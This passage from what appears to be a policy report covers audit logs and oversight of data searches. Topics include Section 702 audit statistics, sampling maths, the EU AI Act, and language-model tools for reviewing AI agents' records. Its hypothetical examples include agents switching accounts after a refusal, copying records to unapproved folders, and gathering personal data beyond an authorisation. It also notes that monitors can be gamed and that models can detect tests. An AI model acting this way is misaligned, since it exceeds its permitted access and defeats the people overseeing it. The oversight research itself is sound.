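| Total, ignoring thousands | 956 | 478 | 613 | 47 |

Each computer adds up its own column and publishes the total. Together, the three totals give 47, the correct number of orders, but no computer has enough information to work out any court's figure. Frankle and colleagues modeled their version on the hierarchy of the federal courts and showed that it ran efficiently at the scale of the whole federal judiciary.

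They suggest that the same framework could apply to other secret processes, and the logs of AI agents would be a plausible case. A tax office might prove that each of its 25,000 searches cited an unexpired authorisation signed by a senior official. An outside body could check this for every search without reading any of them. But someone has to write each rule in a form that a computer can test. It is easy to test dates, signatures and numbers of people, but hard to test whether searching the enforcement division's records was necessary.

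The design also depends on people making the commitments. When several parties are involved, a company's commitment with no matching order from a judge would reveal a problem. But when an agency's AI agent searches the agency's own database, there may be no second party whose records would reveal a missing commitment.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use to evaluate workers or police use to assess evidence. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security. Its preamble distinguishes tax offices' administrative proceedings from law enforcement, so the case agent in the example would probably not count as high-risk. The personnel agent might, if its maker intended it to monitor or evaluate staff.

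Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and supervise its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention a parent agent or an authorisation number, so a company could comply without closing the gap in the personnel example.

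Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 21, a national authority that gives reasons can demand access to the provider's logs, and deployers must cooperate with the authorities. The Act comes closest to queries on request, because the authority receives no logs until it asks.

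If an organisation kept its logs for only six months, an inspector who came once a year could find that it had lawfully deleted half of the year's entries. The hashes would show that the entries had existed, but not what was in them. An overseer that relied on the Act would need to visit at least twice a year or ask the organisation to keep its logs for longer.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

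Technical standards could settle what the logs should contain. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. If the final version included fields for the parent agent and the authorisation, many developers would probably add them without further legislation.

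### When a contractor holds the data

The duties in Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under an organisation's own control, but many organisations search data on somebody else's computers, which Interface calls mediated use. For example, an intelligence service might pay a data broker for the right to search phone location data that stays on the broker's servers. The broker's system then records the searches, and the service may have only a partial log or none.

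This used to be a large gap in British oversight. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* explained that the services generally needed no bulk dataset warrant to use data held by third parties, because they were not "retaining" it. IPCO did not oversee such access either, and could only check whether the services should have obtained warrants for the datasets. It found no breach in those it examined, and recommended that the Government consider extending IPCO's powers.

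Parliament closed much of the gap in 2024 with Part 7B, the regime for datasets on other organisations' systems. The services now need a warrant under the double lock, with the usual exception for urgent cases. However, a warrant does not guarantee a log. The UK Government's *Intelligence services use of third party bulk personal datasets code of practice* asks the services to consider what information about their searches is "reasonably available". An existing record may not count as reasonably available if obtaining it would alert the company to the service's activities or require expensive engineering.

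The service makes this judgement separately for each method of access and decides whether regular audits are feasible. It must be able to show the Commissioner which safeguards it has chosen, and must report any breach of them. In its annual report for 2024, quoted by Interface, IPCO warned that auditing such access might in many cases be technically impossible, or highly undesirable for operational security.

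The concern about security is reasonable, because asking a broker for a list of a service's searches might reveal the service's suspects. But Interface points out that companies may already be able to infer a service's interests from how analysts use their systems. The service could also keep its own log without telling the broker anything, by sending every search through a gateway on its own network that copies the question and the answer. That would cost money, and the code allows services to take engineering costs into account.

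A gateway would work well for simple searches, but much less well if the contractor supplied an AI agent. If the agent made 36 tool calls to answer an analyst's question, the gateway would record only the question and the answer. The 36 entries showing whose data the agent had examined would be on the contractor's servers. To join the two logs, the service would have to send an identifier with its question. It should use a new random identifier each time, and only the service should hold the list linking identifiers to authorisations. Otherwise, a contractor that saw the same authorisation number on 50 questions could group them into one investigation.

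AI agents may also make the limits of Part 7B harder to apply. According to Interface, the Government considers that Part 7B does not cover a company's employee who examines the company's data and reports back to the service. Interface calls this a potential loophole. If the company's AI agent examined the data instead, the service could argue that its staff had only received a report, even though one of its analysts had typed the question and received the answer within seconds. The Government could remove the doubt by stating in the code that a service examines a dataset whenever its staff direct an automated system to search it.

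Other countries' overseers have similar difficulties. Interface questioned practitioners from oversight bodies in Europe and North America, and ten delegations answered in writing. Nine said they could see logs of how their agencies had processed commercially sourced data. But only two said they had a complete picture of the data that agencies sent to companies for processing, while six said they did not. Only one participant answered the question about logs on the companies' own servers, saying that the country's agencies would not let the overseer have them. These counts are only a rough guide, because the respondents spoke for themselves rather than their institutions and some left questions blank.

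Interface recommends that governments make agencies keep an inventory of every database they use, including those on companies' servers. Six delegations said their agencies already had to keep some form of inventory, and two said theirs did not. One participant thought an inventory would help only if agencies kept it up to date, and that otherwise it might be better to get the information from the companies.

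An overseer needs legal power over the companies to do that. One body in the survey can compel companies to help with its investigations, and Vieth and Wetzling found that Norway's oversight committee has a right to information from businesses that assist the intelligence services. An overseer with such power could obtain the contractor's 36 entries and match them to the agency's one question. The agency might still resist. Another practitioner told Interface that trying to look at a company's systems would probably meet considerable pushback, because the agencies regard those systems as operational territory.

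## Checking a sample and checking every query

An overseer with trustworthy logs still has to decide how many entries to read. A random sample can show how often an agency's staff break the rules, but finding every case means reading every entry. The US Justice Department has tried both approaches in reviewing the FBI's searches for Americans' data.

### How many entries to read

Suppose a proportion p of the entries in a log are improper. If a reviewer draws one at random, the chance that it is proper is 1 − p. If she draws n of them, the chance that they are all proper is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

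chance of drawing at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a breach rate of 1%, a sample of 100 entries gives a 63% chance of catching one. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up:

| Breach rate | Entries needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
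| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One reviewer who spends two minutes on each entry and reads for six hours a day could read 299 entries in less than two days, but would need about 166 working days, or eight months, to read 29,956.

If she finds nothing wrong, she can use the same equation to put an upper limit on the breach rate. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the breach rate were more than 3 divided by n, a sample of n entries would be clean less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean entries she can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and after 3,000 a rate above 0.1%. She can't conclude that the rate is zero, since 3,000 clean entries from a log of a million are compatible with as many as 1,000 breaches.

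The number of entries a reviewer needs to check hardly depends on the size of the log, which is convenient for anyone overseeing AI agents. At a breach rate of 1%, the reviewer needs 258 entries from a log of 1,000, 294 from a log of 10,000, and 299 from a log of a million or a billion.

Finding a fixed number of breaches in a growing log is much harder. If 10 of a day's million events are improper, a sample of 299 has only a 0.3% chance of including any of them. Sampling is a good way to discover that many analysts misunderstand a rule, but it is unlikely to catch a single analyst looking up his former wife.

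### When a clean sample misleads

The formula assumes that the reviewer draws entries from the whole log. Inspectors often choose a few people or offices instead and read everything they did, because it is easier to interview a few analysts than hundreds. Suppose 200 analysts have each run 50 queries, and two of them ran only improper ones, so that one query in 100 is improper. A random sample of 300 queries would include at least one improper query about 95% of the time. If the inspector picked six analysts at random and read all 300 of their queries, she would have only a 6% chance of picking either of the two. She would do better to sample queries from everyone first, and then read more from anyone found to have run an improper one.

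She also has to recognise a breach when she sees it. If she recognises only half of them, she needs 598 entries instead of 299. If analysts disguise searches for friends with plausible case numbers, she may recognise none, and no sample will be large enough. An overseer could measure this by mixing invented breaches into the reviewers' work and counting how many they notice.

An overseer who samples from the log can't select searches that the system never recorded. A clean sample of 300 is evidence about the logged searches, but not about searches made with a tool that doesn't write to the log.

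Staff may behave differently if they know what the overseer will read. If the overseer always checks searches that return more than 50 people, an analyst can narrow a search so that it returns 49. The overseer should therefore draw the sample itself, without warning, and only after the agency has sent the hash that fixes the log's contents. Otherwise someone could alter the chosen entries before the overseer reads them.

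### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

A simple random sample gives every entry the same chance of selection, which is fair but can be wasteful. Suppose a police force runs 100,000 queries a year, of which 2,000 are sensitive because they concern journalists, politicians or the officers' own colleagues. Twenty of the sensitive queries and ten of the others are improper. A reviewer who reads 600 queries at random has about a one in six chance of finding an improper one, because only about 12 of the 600 will be sensitive.

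In a stratified sample, the reviewer divides the log into groups and samples each one separately. If she reads 300 of the sensitive queries and 300 of the others, her chance of finding a breach rises to about 96%. Three breaches among the 300 sensitive queries would suggest about 20 in the whole log, or 0.02%. If she instead ignored the groups and divided three by 600, she would report a rate of 0.5%, which is 25 times too high.

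A risk-weighted sample gives riskier entries a higher chance of selection, perhaps based on a score that software computes. A search for a colleague at two in the morning might have a one in two chance, and a routine search one in 1,000. To estimate the total number of breaches, the reviewer counts each breach found in the first kind of search as two and each one found in a routine search as 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but finding a single breach among the routine searches can change it a lot.

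Some checks must remain purely random, whatever the entries' scores. If low-scoring entries can never be selected, reviewers will not see the breaches that the scoring software missed. Every breach they find will have had a high score, so the software will look more accurate than it is. An agency that works out how the software calculates scores could also keep its searches' scores too low to trigger a review.

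The random checks needn't be large. If an overseer reads 300 random low-scoring entries in a month and finds nothing wrong, it can say that probably no more than 1% of all low-scoring entries that month were improper. If it finds nothing wrong for a year, that upper limit falls to about one in 1,200 for the year's entries.

### Tool calls, sessions or authorisations

With AI agents, the overseer also has to decide whether to sample queries or individual tool calls. Suppose an agent makes 36 tool calls for each of the invented fraud unit's 25,000 queries, and 1% of the queries include exactly one improper call. One in 3,600 calls is then improper, so a sample of 299 calls has an 8% chance of including at least one. The overseer would have to sample 10,784 calls for a 95% chance.

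The reviewer could instead draw whole sessions, each containing everything the agents did to answer one query. She would have a 95% chance after reading 299 sessions, which contain 10,764 calls. The amount of reading is almost the same, but she would see each call in the context of the others in its session. A call that retrieves a woman's address may look harmless by itself but alarming after 11 others that retrieved her employer, her car and her children's school.

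A reviewer can learn little from the authorisation about the 25,000 queries made under it. The reviewer could sensibly read every authorisation, since there are few, sample sessions at random under each, and leave most checks on single tool calls to software. If nobody can group the calls into sessions, the reviewer will have to sample individual calls and ask for the surrounding records.

An overseer that samples calls at random and then reads the sessions they came from will see a disproportionate number of long sessions. A session with 360 calls is ten times as likely to be picked as one with 36. That may be useful if long sessions are riskier, but the overseer must correct for it when estimating how many sessions contain a breach.

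### How the Justice Department sampled the FBI's searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. American companies must hand over the messages, which include those that Americans exchanged with the targets. FBI staff can use names, phone numbers or other terms to search the part of this collection that the bureau receives. When a term identifies an American, officials call the search a US person query.

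The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the test for a proper search. The user must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary material.

The department's National Security Division (NSD) reviews the searches. It found few problems at first, but from about 2016 it found more and more improper searches. Many came from batch jobs, in which a user runs a long list of terms with a single justification. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A reviewer who sampled a few offices could easily have missed that batch, and one who came across it would have seen the error rate jump.

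In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the programme's rules each year, ruled that the FBI's procedures as it applied them were inconsistent with the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The court found that the FBI and NSD understood the test differently. It also objected that FBI staff didn't have to write down their reasons for searching for an American, which made NSD's reviews harder. The disagreement lasted, and EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's report that found FBI lawyers and NSD often disagreed over basic definitions and that poor communication delayed reports to the court.

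The FBI began to require reasons in 2019, but let users pick them from a menu. After the court criticised the menu, the FBI made them type an explanation. NSD and the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing measured these error rates:

| Reviewer | Searches | Number checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI auditors | Sample, April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,159 | 18% failed the test |
| FBI auditors | Sample, July 2021 to March 2022 | 558 | 4% failed the test |
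| NSD | Reviews in 2021 | Not stated | 9.4% failed the test |
| NSD | Reviews in 2022 | Not stated | 3.1% failed the test |
| NSD | Random sample not labelled American, May and June 2024 | 498 | 0.8% broke a rule |
| NSD | Reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, searches not labelled American, to January 2025 | 10,667 | 1.4% broke a rule |
| NSD | All searches labelled American, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 1.4% broke a rule, 0.7% failed the test |

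The improvement is large, but the rows are not strictly comparable. The FBI auditors' samples included searches of data collected under other parts of the Act, and NSD staff said the auditors applied the test better in their second audit than in their first. Part of the change in the auditors' figures could therefore have come from how they applied the test.

The 0.8% failure rate from the random sample is also a rough estimate. With four failures among 498 searches, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. In the larger review, one user searching for spam accounted for 43 of the 149 failures. Without that user, the rate would have been about 1.0%.

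NSD currently uses a stratified sample. It reads all batch jobs, all searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians and journalists, and all searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It samples the searches that FBI staff have not labelled as concerning Americans, sends the users questionnaires, and interviews some of them. In its reviews of individual offices, NSD planned to visit the four largest every other year and the rest every three or four years, though it later said it might change the schedule. An office can easily anticipate a fixed schedule like that, but NSD reduced the risk by also sampling the whole bureau at once.

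Staff don't have to record their reasons for searching for a foreigner, and may not remember them weeks later. Since June 2023, at least one mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every search, and staff there told the inspector general that the work was manageable. A similar rule elsewhere would make samples more informative.

### Why the number of searches fell

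The number of searches for Americans fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2024. The first five figures below come from the inspector general, and the last comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
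| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of the rise in 2021. Until that summer, the FBI's systems searched section 702 data unless the user opted out, so many staff searched it without knowing. The FBI then changed the default so that users had to opt in. The court could see no other explanation for the steep fall in the following months. The FBI had also begun to require a lawyer's approval for large batches.

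Changes in counting make the series harder to interpret. The FBI removes repeated search terms before reporting its yearly totals, but NSD's figure of 9,089 may include repeats and covers a different 12 months. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki, cites official totals of 3.4 million for the year ending in November 2021 and about 204,000 for the year ending in November 2022. Repeated terms may account for the difference.

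The 2025 figure may also include searches that the earlier figures left out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) explains that the FBI now records the use of one filtering tool as separate searches. Some of the increase of about a third since 2024 could therefore be due to better record-keeping. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) treats the increase as a rise in searches, and describes the yearly totals as if they were for single months.

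### Every search within 180 days

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 20 April 2024 renewed section 702 for two years. It gave the Justice Department 180 days to audit each search that the FBI labelled as a US person query. That duty was to end on 20 April 2026, or earlier if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing these searches. The Act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search in advance, except when there was a threat of death or serious injury.

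NSD began at once, and each week it obtains logs from the FBI and starts reviewing the previous week's searches. It has no direct access to the FBI's systems, so it asks the bureau's auditors or the person who ran the search for anything the log leaves out. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing checks the same searches separately. Each search gets three reviews, including the approval beforehand.

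NSD judged that 127 of the 9,089 searches in the first year broke the rules, and that 68 of those failed the basic test. In 37 of the 68, the user made a typing error. In 13, the user searched too broadly, usually by forgetting a filter. In the other 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search.

A random sample of 299 searches would have included about four of the 127 failures, enough to show that the overall rate was low. But it would have had only a 45% chance of including at least one of the 18 unjustified searches. To raise that chance to 95%, NSD would have needed to read 1,393 searches, and even then it would have expected to find only about three of the 18. The court's rules require the Government to report every violation it discovers, but sampling would have left most violations undiscovered.

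NSD could audit every search because so few were left, about 175 a week. At the 2021 rate, it would have had to read 57,000 a week, mostly from batch jobs and searches that nobody had meant to run on this data. Changing the default setting and requiring approval for batches did more to make a full audit possible than any improvement in auditing.

The audit's own effect on compliance is hard to isolate, because the error rate had already fallen before 2024 and the FBI introduced several other reforms at about the same time. The Office of the Inspector General did not try to separate their effects. It also relied on NSD's judgements instead of checking individual searches, and warned that one year was too short to show whether the improvement would last.

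Some officials think the checks have gone too far. They told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" and fear of "FISA jail", the nickname for losing access after a mistake, may discourage staff from making useful searches. No one the inspector general interviewed admitted to such reluctance, and nobody had analysed the causes of the decline. The penalties also seem to have been mild. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedure and found negligence in six.

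The stronger complaint is that the FBI's auditing unit for national security was reading the same searches as NSD, even though it had only three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. The inspector general recommended that NSD continue to read all the searches, and that the FBI's auditors use samples or look at matters NSD does not cover. This would use the auditors' time better, because a second full reading of the same log mostly catches what the first reader overlooked, while a sample from elsewhere could reveal searches that were never logged.

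### Searches that escaped the count

The full audit covers only searches that FBI staff have labelled as American. NSD also reviews samples of other searches, and found 66 that should have had that label, or about 0.6% of those it read. One user relying on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. Without these samples, NSD would not have known that its full audit was incomplete. If the FBI runs many searches for foreigners, an error rate of 0.6% could mean a large number of mislabelled searches.

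The software caused a larger gap. The FBI's main system had a filter that let a user choose one person from a list of everyone who had communicated with a target and read that person's messages. NSD learned of it in about August 2024 and concluded that using the filter counted as a search. Because the system had not logged each use, NSD could not tell how often the filter had been used or whether each use was proper. It thought most uses would have passed the test if the original search had. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year after changing the system to record each use.

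The problem may have continued. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* recounts press reports of a sealed ruling of 17 March 2026, in which the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons and records. The court still authorised another year of collection. The Government was due to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had not done so by late October. The Justice Department had reportedly appealed.

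The Brennan Center, which wants tighter limits on the programme, argues that the 2025 counts for the FBI and two other agencies are therefore incomplete. Its argument depends on the same press reports, so nobody outside the Government can yet say how many searches are missing. Eight days after the ruling, the Government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) put compliance at 98.9% for searches that the FBI had identified and NSD had reviewed. That rate also leaves out any searches that staff made through an unlogged filter.

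*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, quotes FBI director Kash Patel boasting of a "continuous double audit". Auditing a log twice gives no protection against a tool that doesn't write to it. NSD's lawyers sometimes find such tools by watching FBI staff use the system, which is a good reason for any overseer to do the same.

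### Who receives the results

All these auditors work inside the executive branch. NSD is independent of the FBI, but both are part of the Justice Department, and NSD also represents the Government before the court. The inspector general is also part of the department, though Congress ordered the 2025 review and congressional committees received the report. The FBI's own auditors work for the same bureau as the people they check. In 2025 the bureau began moving them into its Inspection Division and abolished the post of the senior official who had led them.

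The court receives a notice of each violation NSD identifies, along with quarterly totals of searches that staff wrongly labelled as American. Congress receives reports on violations twice a year and an annual report on disciplinary action. If the FBI searches for a member of Congress, it must promptly tell that member and congressional leaders, unless the director decides that this would impede an investigation. The FBI said it had sent no such notices in the year the inspector general reviewed. The public gets the yearly totals.

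The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, has published three studies of the programme since 2014. Its staff wrote the latest, from April 2026, because the board still lacked a quorum. Congress and the White House received a classified version.

These reports cover the 127 violations but don't include the roughly 8,960 searches that NSD judged proper, so the court and Congress have to trust NSD's judgement of those.

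Congress passed short extensions of section 702, the law behind this system, after April 2026, but the House rejected another on 11 June and the law expired the next day. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's yearly approval ends in March 2027. It is unclear whether the extensions also prolonged the duty to audit every search.

Congress had still not renewed Section 702 in late November, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme and urged Republicans to renew it before the new Congress met. Civil liberties groups asked congressional leaders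 to wait.

A bill the House passed in April would have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American. That would add another reader from the executive branch, but a small sample read by outsiders might be more useful. The court can already appoint independent advisers, and it could ask them to read 300 randomly chosen searches that NSD had passed. If they agreed with NSD about all 300, they could be fairly confident that they would disagree with it about no more than 1% of the rest.

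## Searching logs by machine

Nobody can read a million log entries a day, but software can check them all against a rule in minutes. In 2019, when many European overseers still relied on paper, Vieth and Wetzling proposed tools for picking out the entries a person should read. Most of these tools need little more than arithmetic. Language models can now search AI agents' records for behaviour that is hard to define in a rule, although researchers know more about how consistent the models are at this than how accurate they are.

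### Tools for intelligence overseers

A pattern detector takes the log of who searched for what, when and from where, works out what is usual, and lists the exceptions. In the invented fraud unit, an analyst who normally runs ten queries a day might run 60, or a file that two people open in a normal month might be opened by 30. The methods range from comparing averages and maximums to machine learning. Some software can also replay a user's searches in order. Vieth and Wetzling point out that behaviour that looks suspicious in a log can prove sensible when an inspector follows it step by step. If the replay shows that the analyst was working through 60 companies named in a new authorisation, the inspector can drop the matter.

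The detector is hard to adjust. Broad patterns can overwhelm an overseer with false alarms, and a search that combines too many conditions may never raise an alarm. The detector also treats whatever most people do as normal. When the FBI's systems searched section 702 data by default, staff who unknowingly searched it would not have stood out, because many of their colleagues were doing the same.

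Deletion is easier to check, because a record has either been deleted by its deadline or it hasn't. A deletion monitor compares the deletion log with each dataset's deadline and lists anything overdue. It can also flag deletions made at odd times. If a warrant lets a service keep a dataset for six months and somebody deletes it by hand after four, the overseer might ask why, especially if an inspector had just announced a visit. The weak point is data that an analyst has copied to a separate system with no automatic deletion. The copy may stay there for ever, and the main database's log will show nothing overdue.

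Data-sharing alerts would notify an overseer when a service sends data abroad in a way that deserves a closer look. The software needs a risk rating for each foreign service and a log entry for each transfer that records the recipient and any special protection the data carries. The Dutch services already assessed their partners against five criteria, including the partner's place in a democratic system and its data protection. Vieth and Wetzling suggested storing the ratings in the services' own systems, so that software could flag every transfer to a high-risk partner. The German foreign intelligence service worked with more than 450 other services, so ratings would spare its overseers a lot of reading. But neither the alert nor the sender's log shows what the recipient does with the data.

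An authorisation tracker stores each warrant as a set of fields, such as its purpose, duration, search terms and storage limit, and attaches the warrant's number to all the data the service collects under it. The overseer can then compare what the judge authorised with what the service collected and what its analysts examined. If a service had permission to tap ten sources and its analysts opened material from only two, the judge would have a good reason to question the other eight at renewal. The tracker can also compare the wording of applications. Members of authorising bodies complained to Vieth and Wetzling about stock paragraphs that officials copy from one application to the next, so the software would look for applications that are too similar.

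Another tool searches the stored data itself. Many services must filter out protected material, such as calls between their own country's citizens, but few overseers had tested the filters. An overseer could list phone numbers and names that the filter should have removed, then search the whole database for them without showing the service the list. Repeated searches would produce an error rate that parliament could use to judge whether the legal protection worked.

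### How Denmark scored risk

The Danish Intelligence Oversight Board, with five members and nine staff, used a method adapted from financial auditing to decide where to inspect. It listed every data system it knew about and gave each one points. The table simplifies the scheme that Vieth and Wetzling reproduce.

| Question about the system | Points |
|---|---|
| How significant is it, given its data, staff and automation? | High or unknown 2, medium 1, low 0 |
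| Does anyone check that its operations are legal? | No or unknown 3, yes without relevant logging 1, yes with logging 0 |
| Does the service check its own compliance? | No or unknown 3, unsatisfactorily 1, satisfactorily 0 |
| Did the service's checks find errors? | Breach of law 2, minor 1, none 0 |
| Has the board inspected it? | No 2, yes 0 |
| Did the board find errors? | Breach of law 2, minor 1, none 0 |
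| Did the board make comments? | Material 2, minor 1, none 0 |

The highest figures add up to 16, but no system can score more than 12 because some answers exclude others. For example, a service that never checks itself cannot have found errors. A score of 9 or more means a high risk of breaking the law, and a score of 6 to 8.9 means a medium risk.

Suppose a board scored the tax office's personnel agent this way. The system is significant (2), somebody checks its legality without useful logs (1), the office runs no compliance checks (3), and the board has never inspected it (2). The total is 8. If an inspection then found a breach of the law and led to material comments, the score would rise to 10. A clean inspection would lower it to 6.

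A score like this makes the overseer explain its priorities and shows it which systems it has never visited. Unknown answers count against the service, so the overseer doesn't mistake missing information for safety. However, a service whose superficial checks find nothing scores lower than one that looks properly and discovers a breach. Vieth and Wetzling also warn that scores depend on who assigns them, that a spreadsheet can look complete when a system is missing from it, and that services might learn to predict inspections. They suggest some unannounced visits as well. An inspector might find forgotten systems by counting the servers in a room.

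By 2019, Sweden's defence intelligence inspectorate had reportedly analysed statistics on deleted material, and British inspectors could search the applications in MI5's system. The Dutch overseer, CTIVD, had examined the intelligence services' interception filters and was exploring software to detect data that departed from the standard automatically. Six European oversight bodies had also begun a joint project on audit standards and new methods. Even so, Vieth and Wetzling thought that year that most overseers had hardly started.

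### Executive privilege and other objections

Agencies objected to the tools for the same reasons they objected to direct access, mainly the risk of hacking and the waste of repeating internal audits. Some also cited executive privilege, the principle that a government needs an area of decision for which it alone is responsible. An independent body that received live alerts might come to share operational decisions without sharing responsibility for the country's security. German critics said that parliament directly controls army deployments, but that intelligence was not designed to work that way.

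Vieth and Wetzling replied that Denmark's board was independent and already had direct access to logs and more modern tools than its German counterparts. Denmark's example shows that the arrangement can work, but not that every constitution would allow it. They accepted part of the objection, because an overseer that helps to run an operation will find it hard to criticise it later. Searching last month's log hardly raises this problem, but a live alert is more likely to, particularly if the overseer can order a halt.

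Other critics said overseers would leak. Vieth and Wetzling knew of no case in which a judicial or expert body had leaked sensitive information. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, since few such bodies had enough access to leak much.

Under the paper's proposal, agencies could build and maintain the systems behind the filter tests and sharing alerts, while overseers ran their own checks on them. Overseers could run the risk scores and the deletion monitor more independently. The paper recommends that reformers start with deletion, because agencies also benefit from getting rid of outdated data. It recommends that each overseer hire one or two experienced data analysts, which is a modest request, although the staff would need years to test and adjust the tools.

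### How a language model reads an agent's records

An AI agent's record contains far more text than a database log. It can include the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, its messages to other agents and everything its tools returned. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent wrote a research paper with the help of 79 sub-agents, which it started to do parts of the work. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is roughly ten million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for six hours a day would need more than 100 days to finish.

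Transect is open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and a company called Meridian Labs. Researchers from the institute, its American counterpart and several other organisations have also published a guide to such work, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). Both concern tests of AI models, but an overseer of data access could use much the same process:

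1. Split each long record into sessions or smaller pieces.
2. Have a model summarise each piece, with references to the original entries.
3. Classify the pieces under written definitions, such as "searched for people outside the authorisation".
4. Group similar cases, so that 300 copies of one software fault appear as a single problem.
5. Rank the groups and the remaining single cases by likely seriousness.
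6. Have a person read the original records of those at the top.

Splitting the log is necessary because models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long text, but it can separate the parts of a breach. Pilditch and colleagues therefore showed the model up to three of the agent's outputs on either side of the one it had to label. That would catch a breach spread over a few steps, but not one spread over a day. A second pass over the summaries of the whole session might catch the longer breach, provided the summaries mentioned every part of it.

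At the third step, Dubois and colleagues found that a model sometimes started to carry out the task in the record instead of assessing it, so the instructions must make clear where the record begins and ends. Models also report things that are not in the record. The guide recommends having the model explain its answer and quote the relevant lines before it chooses a label, so that the human reader has something to check. It also recommends an "other" category, since the first definitions rarely cover everything.

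Transect distinguishes between facts that software can copy from the record and labels that a model has to supply. In the research run, ordinary code matched each file an agent read with earlier writes by other agents, and found 922 connections across 131 sessions. An overseer could use the same method to follow personal data from the agent that retrieved it to the one that used it. But the code did not read all the shell commands or direct messages, so it missed some exchanges. It also could not show whether an agent used a file after opening it.

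Working out why an agent opened a file was harder. Fixed rules identified a purpose for 150 of the 922 connections and a model identified one for another 214, which left 558 unclear. A log can therefore show an overseer that personal data passed between two agents without showing why, as was the case for more than half of these transfers.

Transluce's Docent uses language models to help people explore transcripts interactively, whereas Transect applies the same prepared definitions to every run, according to Pilditch and colleagues. An interactive tool suits an inspector who doesn't yet know what to look for. Dubois and colleagues recount that Docent's developers reported a flaw in a set of safety tests. Error messages had shown the AI models a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that they were being tested. The tests' designers had not noticed this beforehand.

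### What each method catches

An overseer can use four broad kinds of method. For each kind, the tax office's records could contain one breach that it is suited to finding and another that it would miss.

| Method | A breach it would find | A breach it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A search under authorisation 2291 returns 340 people instead of 12 | An analyst looks up one neighbour under a valid case number |
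| Statistical outlier | An official who rarely works at night runs 200 searches at 3 a.m. | An official looks up one friend a month during office hours |
| Free-text question | Asked about refused access, the model finds an agent that switched to another account after a refusal | An agent copies records to an unapproved folder, and nobody asks about copying |
| Model judgement | The stated reason is tax fraud, but the agent collects details of a woman's family | The stated reason is false but fits the search perfectly |

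Rules take few resources to run, and anyone can see why a rule raised an alert. But they work badly when the same behaviour can take many forms. Dubois and colleagues wanted to find AI agents that had refused to do their tasks, and began by searching for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few, but other agents refused in different words or gave up. The researchers then wrote definitions of four kinds of behaviour and had a model apply them to whole transcripts.

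An overseer should still use a rule wherever one will do, such as to check whether an authorisation had expired, because a language model can misread a date. The most interesting cases may be those where the methods give different results. If a model classifies a search as justified but a rule shows that the search covered 340 people, a person should review it. METR combined three methods in this way when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

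### Test results and costs

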